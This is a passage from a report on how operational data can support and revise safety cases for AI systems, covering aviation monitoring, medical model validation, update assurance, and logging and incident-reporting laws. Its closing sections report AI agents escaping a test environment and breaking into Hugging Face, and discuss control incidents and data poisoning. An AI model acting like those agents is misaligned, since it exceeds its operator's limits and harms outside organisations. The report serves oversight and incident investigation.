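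Cârlan and colleagues have proposed extending the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. According to Lee and colleagues, the proposed system links claims to live measurements and partly automates revision. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated it on a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. Such an argument may fail even if the outside world stays the same, because fine-tuning the model or giving it a new tool can add abilities that the original tests never measured. But a breach would be harder to interpret than the shuttle's, whose collision rate is linked to the detector's misses by multiplying four numbers. Nobody has an equally well-supported formula linking a hacking score to harm.

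### Flight data monitoring

Airlines have the longest experience of checking routine records for trouble. Under flight data monitoring, software compares each flight with set limits, such as a maximum rate of descent near the ground, and analysts review the flights that exceed them. The US General Accounting Office's *Efforts to Implement Flight Operational Quality Assurance Programs* (1997) describes an airline that found more exceedances in visual than instrument flying and reconsidered its training as a result. The data can therefore reveal a weakness before an accident. Showing how many accidents the practice has prevented is much harder, because airlines also improved their aircraft and training over the same years.

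A crash in Bedford, Massachusetts, shows what can happen when records exist but nobody acts on them. In May 2014 a business jet ran off the runway during an attempted take-off, killing all seven people on board. The crew had not released a lock that holds the control surfaces still while the aircraft is parked, which a full check of the controls would have revealed. The NTSB found from the jet's recorder that the pilots had skipped the full check before 98 per cent of their previous 175 take-offs. Even a very lenient limit on skipped checks would have exposed the habit within weeks.

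An indicator can also keep breaching its threshold until people stop responding. Airlines generally tell pilots to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, such as when the aircraft is too fast. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017), pilots do so in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches. Most of the landings they continue end well, which is probably why they so rarely follow the rule. Ratiu and colleagues propose indicators for the monitoring itself that would detect this problem. One flags a breach that keeps recurring after people have responded to it, and another flags new breaches that occur before anyone has finished analysing the old ones.

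Aviation has not always looked for such early signs. A literature review by Roelen, Piric and de Boer found that the industry's safety metrics had concentrated on adverse events, even though these are rare compared with the number of flights.

### The Epic sepsis model

Field data have contradicted a developer's figures for a medical model already in wide use. Epic, which supplies electronic records to many US hospitals, offered a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported a probability of 0.76 to 0.83 that the model would score a patient with sepsis higher than one without it. Guessing would give 0.5.

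Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine and found an area under the ROC curve of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis, and 88 per cent of the patients it flagged did not have it. Epic replied that hospitals needed to tune the model before using it. Whether or not tuning would have helped, the model was less accurate at this hospital than its published figures, and only local records could show that.

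STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients first. Kamran and colleagues' *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024) later found that the original model scored 0.87 over whole hospital stays, but only 0.53 when the measurement was limited to predictions made before doctors ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent skill may have come from records of what doctors did once they suspected sepsis. An indicator for such a model should therefore count only predictions made early enough to help.

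### Detecting drift

Confirmed errors are the best evidence that a model has got worse, but they can take months to collect, so developers also watch for drift in the model's inputs and outputs, which they can measure immediately. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) includes drift monitoring among the evidence that aviation needs for AI, but describes the practical guidance for the operational phase as vague.

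One common measure, the population stability index, sorts inputs into categories and compares their shares in testing (*e*) and in service (*a*):

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a ÷ e)

By convention, an index below 0.1 means little change and an index above 0.25 means a large change. On the shuttles' first route, 10 per cent of test encounters were in rain. If that share rises to 30 per cent in service, the index reaches 0.27 and triggers the alarm. But under the invented miss rates used earlier for that route, the claim about the detector becomes false as soon as rain exceeds a sixth of encounters, when the index is only 0.04. The developer would do better to base the alarm threshold on the safety case than on the convention.

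A change in the inputs can also be harmless. When the town hangs up its Christmas lights, the colours in every evening image change and the index may rise sharply, yet the detector may find pedestrians as well as before. An alarm about inputs is a reason to label a fresh sample and measure the miss rate, but it does not by itself contradict any claim about accuracy. *Tracking the Risk of a Deployed Model and Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) describes a method that monitors errors directly and raises an alarm only when the error rate has risen by more than a chosen tolerance. This method ignores harmless drift, but it needs a continuing supply of correct labels.

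Input checks also miss changes in what the inputs mean. Once people learn that the shuttles always stop, a man waiting at the kerb may be about to step out, even though he looks the same as a man who stayed on the kerb last year.

Changes in a model's outputs can also give an early warning. Wong and colleagues reported in a second 2021 paper that the share of patients who triggered Epic's sepsis alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 per cent in 24 US hospitals around the arrival of Covid-19. The rise was evidence that something had changed, but because the patients were sicker, it could not establish how many of the extra alerts were false.

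More indicators produce more false alarms. If a safety case has 50 indicators, and each has a 2 per cent chance of a false breach every month, the operator should expect an average of one false alarm a month. Thresholds that are harder to breach reduce false alarms but also make real problems harder to detect. Over one 100-day period, the harbour route's threshold of 30 misses has about a 96 per cent chance of catching a detector that misses 2 in 1,000, but only about a 50 per cent chance of catching one that misses 1.5 in 1,000.

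A running total can reveal a modest, lasting change sooner. The town expects two misses every ten days. After each ten-day period, it adds the number of misses to a score, subtracts 2.5, and resets the score to zero if it is negative. Suppose the 30 misses arrived as 2, 1, 3, 4, 2, 4, 3, 5, 2 and 4. The score reaches 6 after the eighth period, so an alarm set at 5 would sound on day 80 instead of day 100. The developer can choose the alarm level by simulating how often a detector that meets its claim would set it off.

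### Can a revised case excuse anything?

If a developer can revise a safety case whenever the data contradict it, the data may never show that it is wrong. After 30 misses, for example, the developer could change the assumed miss rate to 1.5 in 1,000 and adjust another number to compensate, so that the argument works again. Denney and colleagues' update rule has this weakness. After a breach, it recalculates the probability of an event from the pooled data and derives the next threshold from the new probability, so if a system keeps getting worse, its threshold loosens each time. Their safeguard is the approved limit on overall risk, which the rule does not change.

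They also remark that if an argument needs updating after operation, it was invalid to begin with. That is true of a detector that never met its claim, but it seems too harsh for the first shuttle route, where the assumption about pedestrians was correct until the school opened.

The usual reply to the sceptic is to set the thresholds in advance, along with the response to each breach and the person who must order it. The definitions of what counts as a miss must also be set in advance. Suppose the developer reviews the 30 recordings and excludes six because the pedestrians were so well hidden. With 24 misses, the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.21 and there is no longer a breach. The exclusion might be reasonable, but the developer made it after seeing how it would change the result.

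Some thresholds will turn out to be badly chosen and need to change. If the developer wants the harbour case to allow 1 miss in 500, it has to show that at most 1 in 80 of the remaining encounters ends in harm, instead of the 1 in 40 in the current case. It needs evidence for that figure, such as new impact tests, and can't choose it just to keep the calculated risk within the limit. An independent reviewer should approve the change before it takes effect. The restrictions on the service should stay in place until then, and the old threshold and the breach should stay on file.

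## Can operational data improve a system while its safety claims stay the same?

When field data contradict a claim, the developer can keep the claim and improve the system. The harbour shuttles' developer might add the 30 recordings of missed pedestrians to the training images, retrain the detector and install the new version without changing the limit of 1 miss in 1,000. Developers also retrain when no claim is in doubt, because more data often improves a detector.

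The wording of the claim stays the same after such an update, but the evidence has to change because the old test results describe a network with different weights. The claim deserves more confidence if the new version passes harder tests than the old one did, and less if the developer ran only a quick check, even if the new detector is better, because nobody has established that yet. It can also deserve less confidence without any update, for example if a reviewer finds wrong labels in the original test images.

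A safety claim may also come to cover more while its wording stays the same. EASA defines a "novelty" as data that lies inside the operating domain as written, but would lie outside it if the developer had described the domain with one more parameter. Riders of hired scooters might be an example on the first shuttle route. After analysing them, the developer may extend the domain to include them. The claim that the shuttles are safe in their operating domain would then need evidence about scooters, even though its wording had not changed.

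### Learned and learning systems

The FAA distinguishes learned systems, whose algorithms the designer directly controls, from learning systems, whose algorithms adapt in service. A developer can retrain a learned system on service data, but the FAA requires safety assurance for each version, so a safety claim can stay the same after an update only if new evidence supports it.

A company therefore can't release corrections faster than it can assure them. The FAA wants future methods to include "sufficient and proportional strategies" for assuring a revision, but doesn't specify how much retesting that requires. An engineer who changes one line of conventional code can often trace which functions it affects and retest those, but retraining can change every weight in the network, so it is hard to show that any part of the detector's behaviour is unaffected.

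In a learning system, the model keeps changing while people depend on it. If each of the 50 shuttles adjusted its own detector every night, the fleet would produce 18,250 versions a year, and after the first night no two shuttles would have quite the same detector. A miss by shuttle 12 would then be weaker evidence about the other 49.

A system retrained on operational data can also get worse. A neural network trained on new examples may lose abilities it learned from old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. For example, a detector retrained on data from bright summer evenings might do badly in November. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick et al., 2017) describes a partial remedy that limits changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks.

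A shuttle that learned on the street would also need labels, but nobody would be there to supply them. If its software treated every stop triggered by the laser scanner as a missed pedestrian, the detector would learn from plastic bags mislabelled as pedestrians and would never learn from people whom both sensors missed. Outsiders could also carry out what EASA's glossary calls poisoning attacks, altering data to steer what an algorithm learns, because a system that trains itself on a public road takes its data from anyone who walks past.

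The FAA warns that learning systems may adapt in ways that weaken their original safety profile, and says new safeguards will be needed in case they learn inaccurate lessons. In July 2024 it expected work on assuring learning systems to remain at an early research stage for more than three years. It thought internationally agreed methods for highly critical learned systems, which do not keep learning in operation, might be possible in three to five years.

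### EASA's proposed limits

EASA calls the two kinds of training offline and online learning. Online learning updates the model's parameters continuously, using operational data. The FAA avoids these terms because "online" might suggest a connection to the internet.

According to *Navigating the Runway*, an article from the aviation training publisher Halldale, EASA says its proposed rules do not permit continuous or online learning during operations in certified environments "at this stage". Developers would have to train offline and introduce updates through controlled, documented changes, while monitoring in service checks for worsening performance. A developer who retrained the shuttles' detector every night at headquarters and installed it every morning would technically be learning offline. The change process would be the constraint on that developer, so its strictness matters more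 than whether the learning counts as offline.

These limits are not yet law. EASA published the proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, and Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* gave February 2026 as the end of the consultation. EASA still described it as a proposal in a paper for a September 2026 conference. EASA also took comments until 12 August on its draft third concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning. That addition doesn't by itself allow models to learn in service, because a developer can finish the trial and error in a simulator and then freeze the model.

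Pilots may restrict the supply of data for retraining. Halldale quotes the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, as saying that companies should use pilots' operational data only with the pilots' collective consent. The association also opposes manufacturers pooling the data for commercial purposes, and wants any use to stay within the scope of the system as originally certified. An airline might therefore be allowed to monitor a landing aid with its flight data, but the manufacturer might not be allowed to train the next model on that data.

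### Why a better average is not enough

Suppose the harbour developer has another version of the detector ready some months after the repair. It runs the old and new versions on 20,000 recorded encounters, 1,000 of them with wheelchair users. Besides the overall limit, the safety case now includes the claim that the detector misses at most 2 people per 1,000 in every group of pedestrians.

| Pedestrians | Encounters | Missed by the old version | Missed by the new version |
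|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users | 1,000 | 1 | 4 |
| Everyone else | 19,000 | 19 | 10 |
| Total | 20,000 | 20 | 14 |

The new version misses 30 per cent fewer people in total, but its observed miss rate for wheelchair users is 4 per 1,000, twice what the claim allows. It would also miss more people in total than the old version if wheelchair users made up more than about 14 per cent of pedestrians, as they might outside a rehabilitation clinic.

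Four misses are too few to estimate the new version's miss rate precisely. A detector that only just met the limit would miss two wheelchair users in 1,000 on average, and would miss four or more about one time in seven. The new version's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 10 per 1,000. The old version's single miss does not establish the claim either. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is within the limit, the developer would need 1,500 wheelchair encounters with no misses, or about 2,400 with one miss.

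The overall improvement is no better supported. Suppose the new version finds 14 of the 20 people the old one missed, but misses 8 whom the old one found. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the new one would also occur about one time in seven. The developer wants to make the change and has to support the claim, so it seems reasonable to keep the old version until more data are available. Staging 3,000 wheelchair encounters on a track should help, because they would produce about 12 misses if the true rate is 4 per 1,000, compared with about 6 if the rate is at the limit.

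The developer could also install both versions and have the shuttle respond to anyone that either version detects. In this example, the shuttle would then miss only the six people whom both versions missed. It would need a more powerful computer and would probably brake more often when no one is there.

The result also depends on how the developer chose the recordings. If the developer had kept only the encounters in which the old version failed, the new version could hardly have done worse on them. Even a detector of the same quality would find a few of those people by chance, and the replay would leave out the encounters in which the new version might make new errors. A fair comparison needs a large sample of encounters that the old version handled correctly.

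Replaying even a fair sample of logs shows only what each detector would have reported, not how people would have reacted to a shuttle that braked earlier or later. Replay can therefore support a claim about missed detections, but a claim about collisions also needs evidence from simulation, track trials or cautious use on the road.

### New errors after an update

Researchers have found this pattern in many kinds of model. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, measured how often a new model is right on the cases that its predecessor got right:

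compatibility = (cases both versions get right) ÷ (cases the old version gets right)

In the harbour replay this is 19,972 ÷ 19,980, or 99.96 per cent. Even at that percentage, the eight new errors make up more than half of the new version's misses. For a system that is nearly always right, the number of new errors is more informative than the percentage.

Bansal and colleagues considered people who work alongside a model and learn when to rely on it. A remote supervisor who has seen the detector identify wheelchairs reliably for a year may stop checking for them. If an update then introduces errors on wheelchairs, the supervisor and detector together can perform worse, even if the detector is more accurate on average. On three tasks, including predicting deaths in hospital, ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates. Penalising new errors during training made updates more compatible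 but reduced accuracy somewhat.

In image classification, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021) call such errors "negative flips". Their *Positive-Congruent Training* describes how to train the new model to agree with the old one mainly where the old one was right. Combining several networks reduced the flips further.

Field data are also often labelled less reliably than a developer's test data. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* that training on large, noisy data sets often introduced many new errors even when accuracy rose. If the reviewers of the shuttle recordings often mislabel wheelchairs as pushchairs, a large new batch of recordings could make the detector better on average but worse for wheelchair users.

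Language models can change in the same way without their users' control. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent, while GPT-3.5 became much better at the same task. They attributed GPT-4's decline partly to the model no longer working through the steps when asked. These models are long out of date, but the experiment is a good reason for a company that builds on another company's model to keep its own tests and run them after every change.

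EASA calls a learning algorithm stable if small changes to the training data don't change the resulting model much. A developer can test this by training several detectors with and without the new recordings and comparing their errors. If the detectors differ from one another as much as they differ from the old version, the new recordings probably didn't cause the change.

### Limiting a learned component with an assured monitor

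A system's performance can change under a fixed safety claim if the claim depends mainly on something that doesn't change. Lui Sha set out this idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller normally runs the system, and a simpler, thoroughly verified one takes over before the system reaches a state it can't recover from. Engineers can then upgrade the complex controller without verifying it to the same standard. Sha's examples include the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's.

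The shuttle's laser scanner plays this part, but the freedom to update involves a trade-off. On the first route, the detector and scanner together must not fail to stop the shuttle for more than 1 pedestrian in 4 million. The developer can divide this requirement between the two in different ways.

| Detector misses at most | Scanner then fails at most | Staged encounters needed to test the scanner |
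|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 40,000 | 120,000 |
| No claim | 1 in 4 million | 12 million |

In the second row, almost any competent detector would meet its claim, so the developer could update it freely after a fairly short test. But at 40 encounters an afternoon, testing the scanner would take 3,000 afternoons. In the last row, the developer would not need to make any claim about the detector, but tests alone could not practically establish the claim about the scanner. Most of the confidence would have to come from analysing the scanner's design, which is more realistic for a simple device than for a neural network.

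The monitor also has to act early enough. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 3 metres per second squared, a shuttle needs about 5.2 metres to stop from 18 kilometres an hour and 9.4 metres from 25 kilometres an hour. A scanner set to react at 6 metres therefore protects people only at the lower speed. The developer must make sure that no update can raise the speed, change the scanner's settings or switch it off. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking before the crash in Tempe.

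A harder condition is that the update must not leave the monitor with cases it is more likely to miss. Suppose a new detector misses only 1 pedestrian in 8,000, half as many as the claim allows, but nearly all of those misses happen in heavy rain, where the scanner fails 1 time in 300. The pair now fails for 1 pedestrian in 2.4 million instead of 1 in 4 million, so the shuttle is more dangerous even though the detector has improved and the scanner hasn't changed. After an update, the developer should therefore test the scanner on the kinds of encounter that the new detector misses.

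The FAA has doubts about these arrangements. It asks whether designers have built the monitor's model of danger correctly, and how much confidence should be enough to accept that the backup is safe. It also asks why a safe backup isn't used as the main system. In the shuttle's case, the scanner can only stop the vehicle, and a shuttle that stopped for every solid object would be of little use to passengers.

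### Changes approved in advance

A regulator can also approve a set of future changes together with the tests that each must pass. In the United States, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to do this for medical devices in December 2022. A manufacturer that follows an authorised predetermined change control plan does not need a new submission for each change the plan covers. The FDA issued final guidance for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*.

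A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the intended changes, which should be few, specific and verifiable. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it and install the update, with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together. The device must keep its intended use, and a change outside the plan generally needs a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

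In a 2019 discussion paper that preceded the guidance, the FDA gave the example of intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to use field data to reduce false alarms without losing sensitivity, and to correct poor performance in particular groups of patients. It could release a version with these improvements under the plan, but a version that predicted instability 15 minutes ahead would make a new claim, and the manufacturer would have to return to the regulator. An early real plan accompanied Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software helps people who are not ultrasound specialists take images of the heart.

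A plan's value depends on its acceptance test. If the harbour developer's protocol only required fewer misses in total, it would approve the version that does worse for wheelchair users. To prevent this, it would have to name the groups, and set the minimum number of encounters and the highest acceptable miss rate for each, before anyone saw the new version's results.

Small losses can also accumulate over repeated updates. Suppose a protocol accepts any version whose miss rate is at most 10 per cent higher than the last one's, because the tests can't detect a smaller difference. After twelve such updates, the miss rate could be more than three times the original. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) studied this problem in *Approval Policies for Modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They called it "bio-creep", a term from drug trials, where each new drug may be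 slightly worse than the one it replaces. In their simulations, performance regularly declined under simple approval rules. Rules that controlled the error rate over the whole series of updates prevented this and still approved most of the useful changes. The simulations assumed that the patient population stayed the same.

Comparing each version with a fixed baseline also helps. US law has a similar rule for manufacturers seeking clearance for a new medical device based on its similarity to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version that the FDA originally cleared or approved, rather than a version later changed under the plan.

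The European Union's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in service, changes are not substantial if the provider determined them by the time of the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

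The Act therefore permits learning in service, which EASA's proposal rules out for now. The Act also requires providers to reduce the risk that a system's biased outputs will feed back into its own training. Suppose a town buys traffic-light software that keeps adjusting to traffic. If the provider's documentation specified the range of adjustments and their expected effect on performance, the software could change within that range without a new assessment. The provider would need a new assessment if the software began to alter pedestrian crossing times, which the documentation did not mention, and this affected compliance with the Act.

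The American check is stronger because the FDA reviews a plan before the manufacturer can use it, whereas the AI Act lets providers of many high-risk systems, including traffic management, assess their own conformity. A provider could then write a permissive plan and approve it too. The Act's requirements apply to aviation and road vehicles indirectly, through those sectors' own legislation, so the Act's definition would not apply directly to the shuttles. EASA describes its task as applying the Act coherently with existing aviation certification.

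### How much field evidence a new version may inherit

A fleet that updates its software every month never collects a long record for any version. In 30 days the 50 shuttles run 15,000 hours. If they have no harmful collision in that time, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the collision rate of one per 5,000 hours, which is 2,000 times the rate in the main claim. Evidence from earlier versions would be valuable, and some of it applies to a new version better than the rest.

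| Evidence on the first route | Does it still apply after the detector changes? |
|---|---|
| Pedestrians step into a shuttle's path twice an hour | Yes, unless the new version drives in a way that changes their behaviour |
| The detector misses fewer than 1 in 4,000 | No, but the developer can replay the recordings |
| The scanner then fails at most 1 time in 1,000 | Only if the new detector misses people in similar conditions |
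| At most 1 in 10 of the remaining encounters is harmful | Yes, if the shuttles' speed and bodywork stay the same |

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) treat the problem mathematically in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-Be-Better One*. They combine the old system's record with the assessor's confidence that the new one is at least as good. A simple lower limit shows how much depends on that second judgement. If *c* is the confidence that the old version met the claim and *q* is the confidence that the new version is no worse, the confidence that the new version meets it is at least

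c + q − 1

With 95 per cent confidence in the old version and 90 per cent in the comparison, this gives 85 per cent. The actual figure may be higher, but an assessor would need more information to justify it. A long record for the old version can't compensate for a weak comparison, because even if *c* were 100 per cent, the guaranteed confidence would be only *q*. A replay as ambiguous as the harbour one would not justify a high value of *q*.

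Replaying the same recordings for version after version also weakens the comparison. If the developer requires no misses in 12,000 recorded encounters, a detector exactly at the limit of 1 in 4,000 would pass about 5 per cent of the time. If the developer tries 20 such detectors on separate sets of recordings, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent. Reusing one set lowers that chance somewhat, but the developer learns which encounters are difficult and may start to design for them. An independent reviewer should therefore keep some of the recordings and replace them regularly.

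Shadow running supplies fresh recordings without putting anyone at risk. The new detector runs in the shuttles and its outputs are logged, while the old one still controls the brakes. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post, reports that EASA's draft third concept paper allows "shadow operations" to gather service experience. At 1,000 encounters a day, the fleet would collect 12,000 in 12 days, provided that the scanner and human reviewers confirmed the misses. A detector twice as good as the claim requires would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing them without a miss, so the developer should usually plan for a longer trial. The developer would still have to find out how people react to the new version's driving, perhaps by giving it control of five shuttles before the other 45.

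## What do laws require to be recorded, and for what purpose?

Developers have their own reasons to keep recordings, such as retraining a detector, but laws require some records regardless. These records serve four purposes: deciding whether a system may enter service, monitoring it in service, investigating failures, and settling who pays for harm. The table groups the main rules for AI, aircraft and road vehicles by the purpose each serves most directly, and gives their status in mid-November 2026.

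| Purpose | Rule | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 18 | A built-in ability to log events; design documents kept for ten years | Applies from December 2027 |
| Approval before use | EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Evidence that AI in aviation is trustworthy | Proposal |
| Monitoring in service | EU AI Act, Articles 19, 26 and 72 | Logs kept for at least six months; a plan for analysing performance | Applies from December 2027 |
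| Monitoring in service | US order on automated-vehicle crashes | Crash reports to the road safety regulator | Amended June 2025 |
| Monitoring in service | Frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois | Reports of certain safety incidents | Enacted |
| Investigation | EU AI Act, Article 73 | A report and an investigation after a serious incident | Applies from December 2027 |
| Investigation | UN Regulation No. 157 | A record of whether the driver or the car was in control | In force |
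| Investigation | US agencies' practices for AI agents | Preserved logs and model versions | Voluntary |
| Investigation | Shared AI Findings Exchange | Confidential incident reports between companies | Draft |
| Liability | German Road Traffic Act, section 63a | Time and position whenever control changes hands | In force |

The approval rules make little use of operational data. Under Article 12, no one may sell a high-risk system unless it can log events, but the events it later logs do not affect the initial approval.

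### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's high-risk systems include safety software for managing road traffic, such as a program that adjusts a town's traffic lights. Article 12 requires the program to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records should help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the program after sale. The Act lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match and who checked the result. The traffic program's developer has to draw up its own list, probably with help from the logging standards that ISO/IEC and CEN are preparing.

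Article 19 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to keep the logs it controls. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, here the town. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless another law, especially on data protection, sets a different period. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years. Someone investigating a five-year-old fault might therefore find the original test report but none of the logs.

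Article 72 comes closest to making operational data part of safety assurance. The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. It must write its plan for doing this before sale. The town must also monitor the program. If the town has reason to think the lights have become dangerous, Article 26 requires it to tell the provider and the authorities and to suspend use.

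Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Suppose the program shortens the green light at a crossing, and a car badly injures an elderly man who is still in the road. The provider must report this once it establishes a reasonable likelihood that the program was the cause, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. For a death, the limit is 10 days. The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the program in a way that could hide the cause. If the driver had braked in time, Article 73 would not require a report, even though the log of the traffic lights would be the same.

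These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as the traffic program, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Articles 72 and 73 concern only high-risk systems, so in practice they apply from the same dates. Systems on the market by those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

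### Aircraft and road vehicles

The AI Act applies only indirectly to aviation. EASA based NPA 2025-07 on the section of the Act that contains Article 12 but not Articles 19, 26, 72 or 73, and hopes the same specifications will later support AI in parts of aviation that the Act does not name. Aviation already has its own reporting rules, including a 2014 EU regulation that gives staff 72 hours to report events that posed a significant risk, even if nobody was hurt. Those rules therefore cover near misses, which Article 73 leaves out.

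UN Regulation No. 157 requires cars with automated lane-keeping systems to have a recorder, and requires manufacturers to monitor incidents involving these systems and report critical ones to the authority that approved the car. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving systems in general and sent it for a vote in June. The draft would require manufacturers to present a safety case before approval, then monitor their vehicles in service and report on them.

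The US road safety regulator's order covers crashes in which the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Since June 2025, companies have had five days to report the most serious ones, such as those that kill someone or send someone to hospital. For driverless cars, they must also report less serious crashes every month if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. The regulator uses the reports to look for defects. Companies may ask it to keep confidential three details that outsiders would need to test a safety claim: the software version, the written description of the crash, and whether the car was within its operating domain.

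Germany's Road Traffic Act explicitly requires records for use in liability claims. A car with automated driving must store its position and the time whenever control passes between driver and machine. These data are normally kept for six months, or three years after an accident, and the owner must make them available to people who need them to bring or defend a claim. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, a court presumes that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose evidence the court has ordered it to produce. The company then has to prove otherwise. The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question. The directive's preamble gives the lack of a required logging function as an example, so a logging rule written for monitoring could decide a claim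 for damages.

### State laws on frontier AI

California, New York and Illinois regulate the developers of frontier models directly. According to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026), all three states require developers to report certain safety incidents, and require those with annual revenue above $500 million to publish their safety frameworks. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours.

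The first prominent test of California's law was the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that state officials said the intrusion fell below the threshold for a mandatory report. Developers have to report only incidents that involve death, injury or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Under the law, a catastrophe means at least 50 deaths, chemical or biological weapons, or more than $1 billion in theft or damage. The agents injured nobody, and the only customer content they reached was five data sets, according to Hugging Face's account in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

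When SB 53 was signed in 2025, Jacobs, in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*, described it as covering autonomous cyberattacks. The law mentions them as one way a catastrophe could come about. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, regards its narrow scope as a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the intrusion, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In September the governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to recommend by 16 November how to extend the reporting duty to losses of control.

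LaRoche's main criticism is that the state laws do not specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep. A developer could delete the messages showing how its agents left a test environment and still report the incident on time. Nobody could then check the developer's explanation or test its fix against the original sequence of events. METR's reconstruction of the Hugging Face intrusion depended on surviving messages, which the state laws did not require OpenAI to keep.

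GovAI also criticizes the EU's rules. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the intrusion, but the rules do not require an independent investigation or the routine sharing of lessons with other developers. GovAI wants reporting duties to cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also wants laws to specify which data developers must preserve, and to require better ways of identifying which agent acted and independent investigations of the most serious cases. Developers would then have to plan repairs, and regulators would check that they had made them.

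Requiring developers to keep their logs seems the most urgent of these changes, because investigators could then study incidents that nobody thought worth reporting at the time. Lowering the reporting threshold alone would produce more reports with the same gaps in the evidence.

### Voluntary practices

On 16 October, three US agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) published ten voluntary practices for developers that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the practices on evidence. Developers should keep time-stamped logs that resist tampering. They should also preserve model weights, test environments and records of actions that safeguards blocked, as far as an investigation needs them. Before resuming work, they should check that the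 strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. The record of the failure then helps them decide whether to let the agents run again.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits set by its operator, which excludes actions instructed by an attacker. If the town's booking agent cancelled a brake inspection because it followed instructions in a malicious email, this would not primarily be a control incident. It could be one if the agent had exceeded its authority unprompted. The town can't tell which happened until someone examines the log, so it needs the same records in both cases.

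TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* objects that the practices are written for laboratories and not for the organisations that their agents break into. Its author, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, says the recommended monitoring leaves out the accounts and access tokens that agents act through. He has a commercial interest, but his point about evidence is a good one, because the system that receives an agent's request keeps its own log, which the agent did not write and usually can't alter. NIST plans more guidance, including a possible update of its advice on managing logs, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

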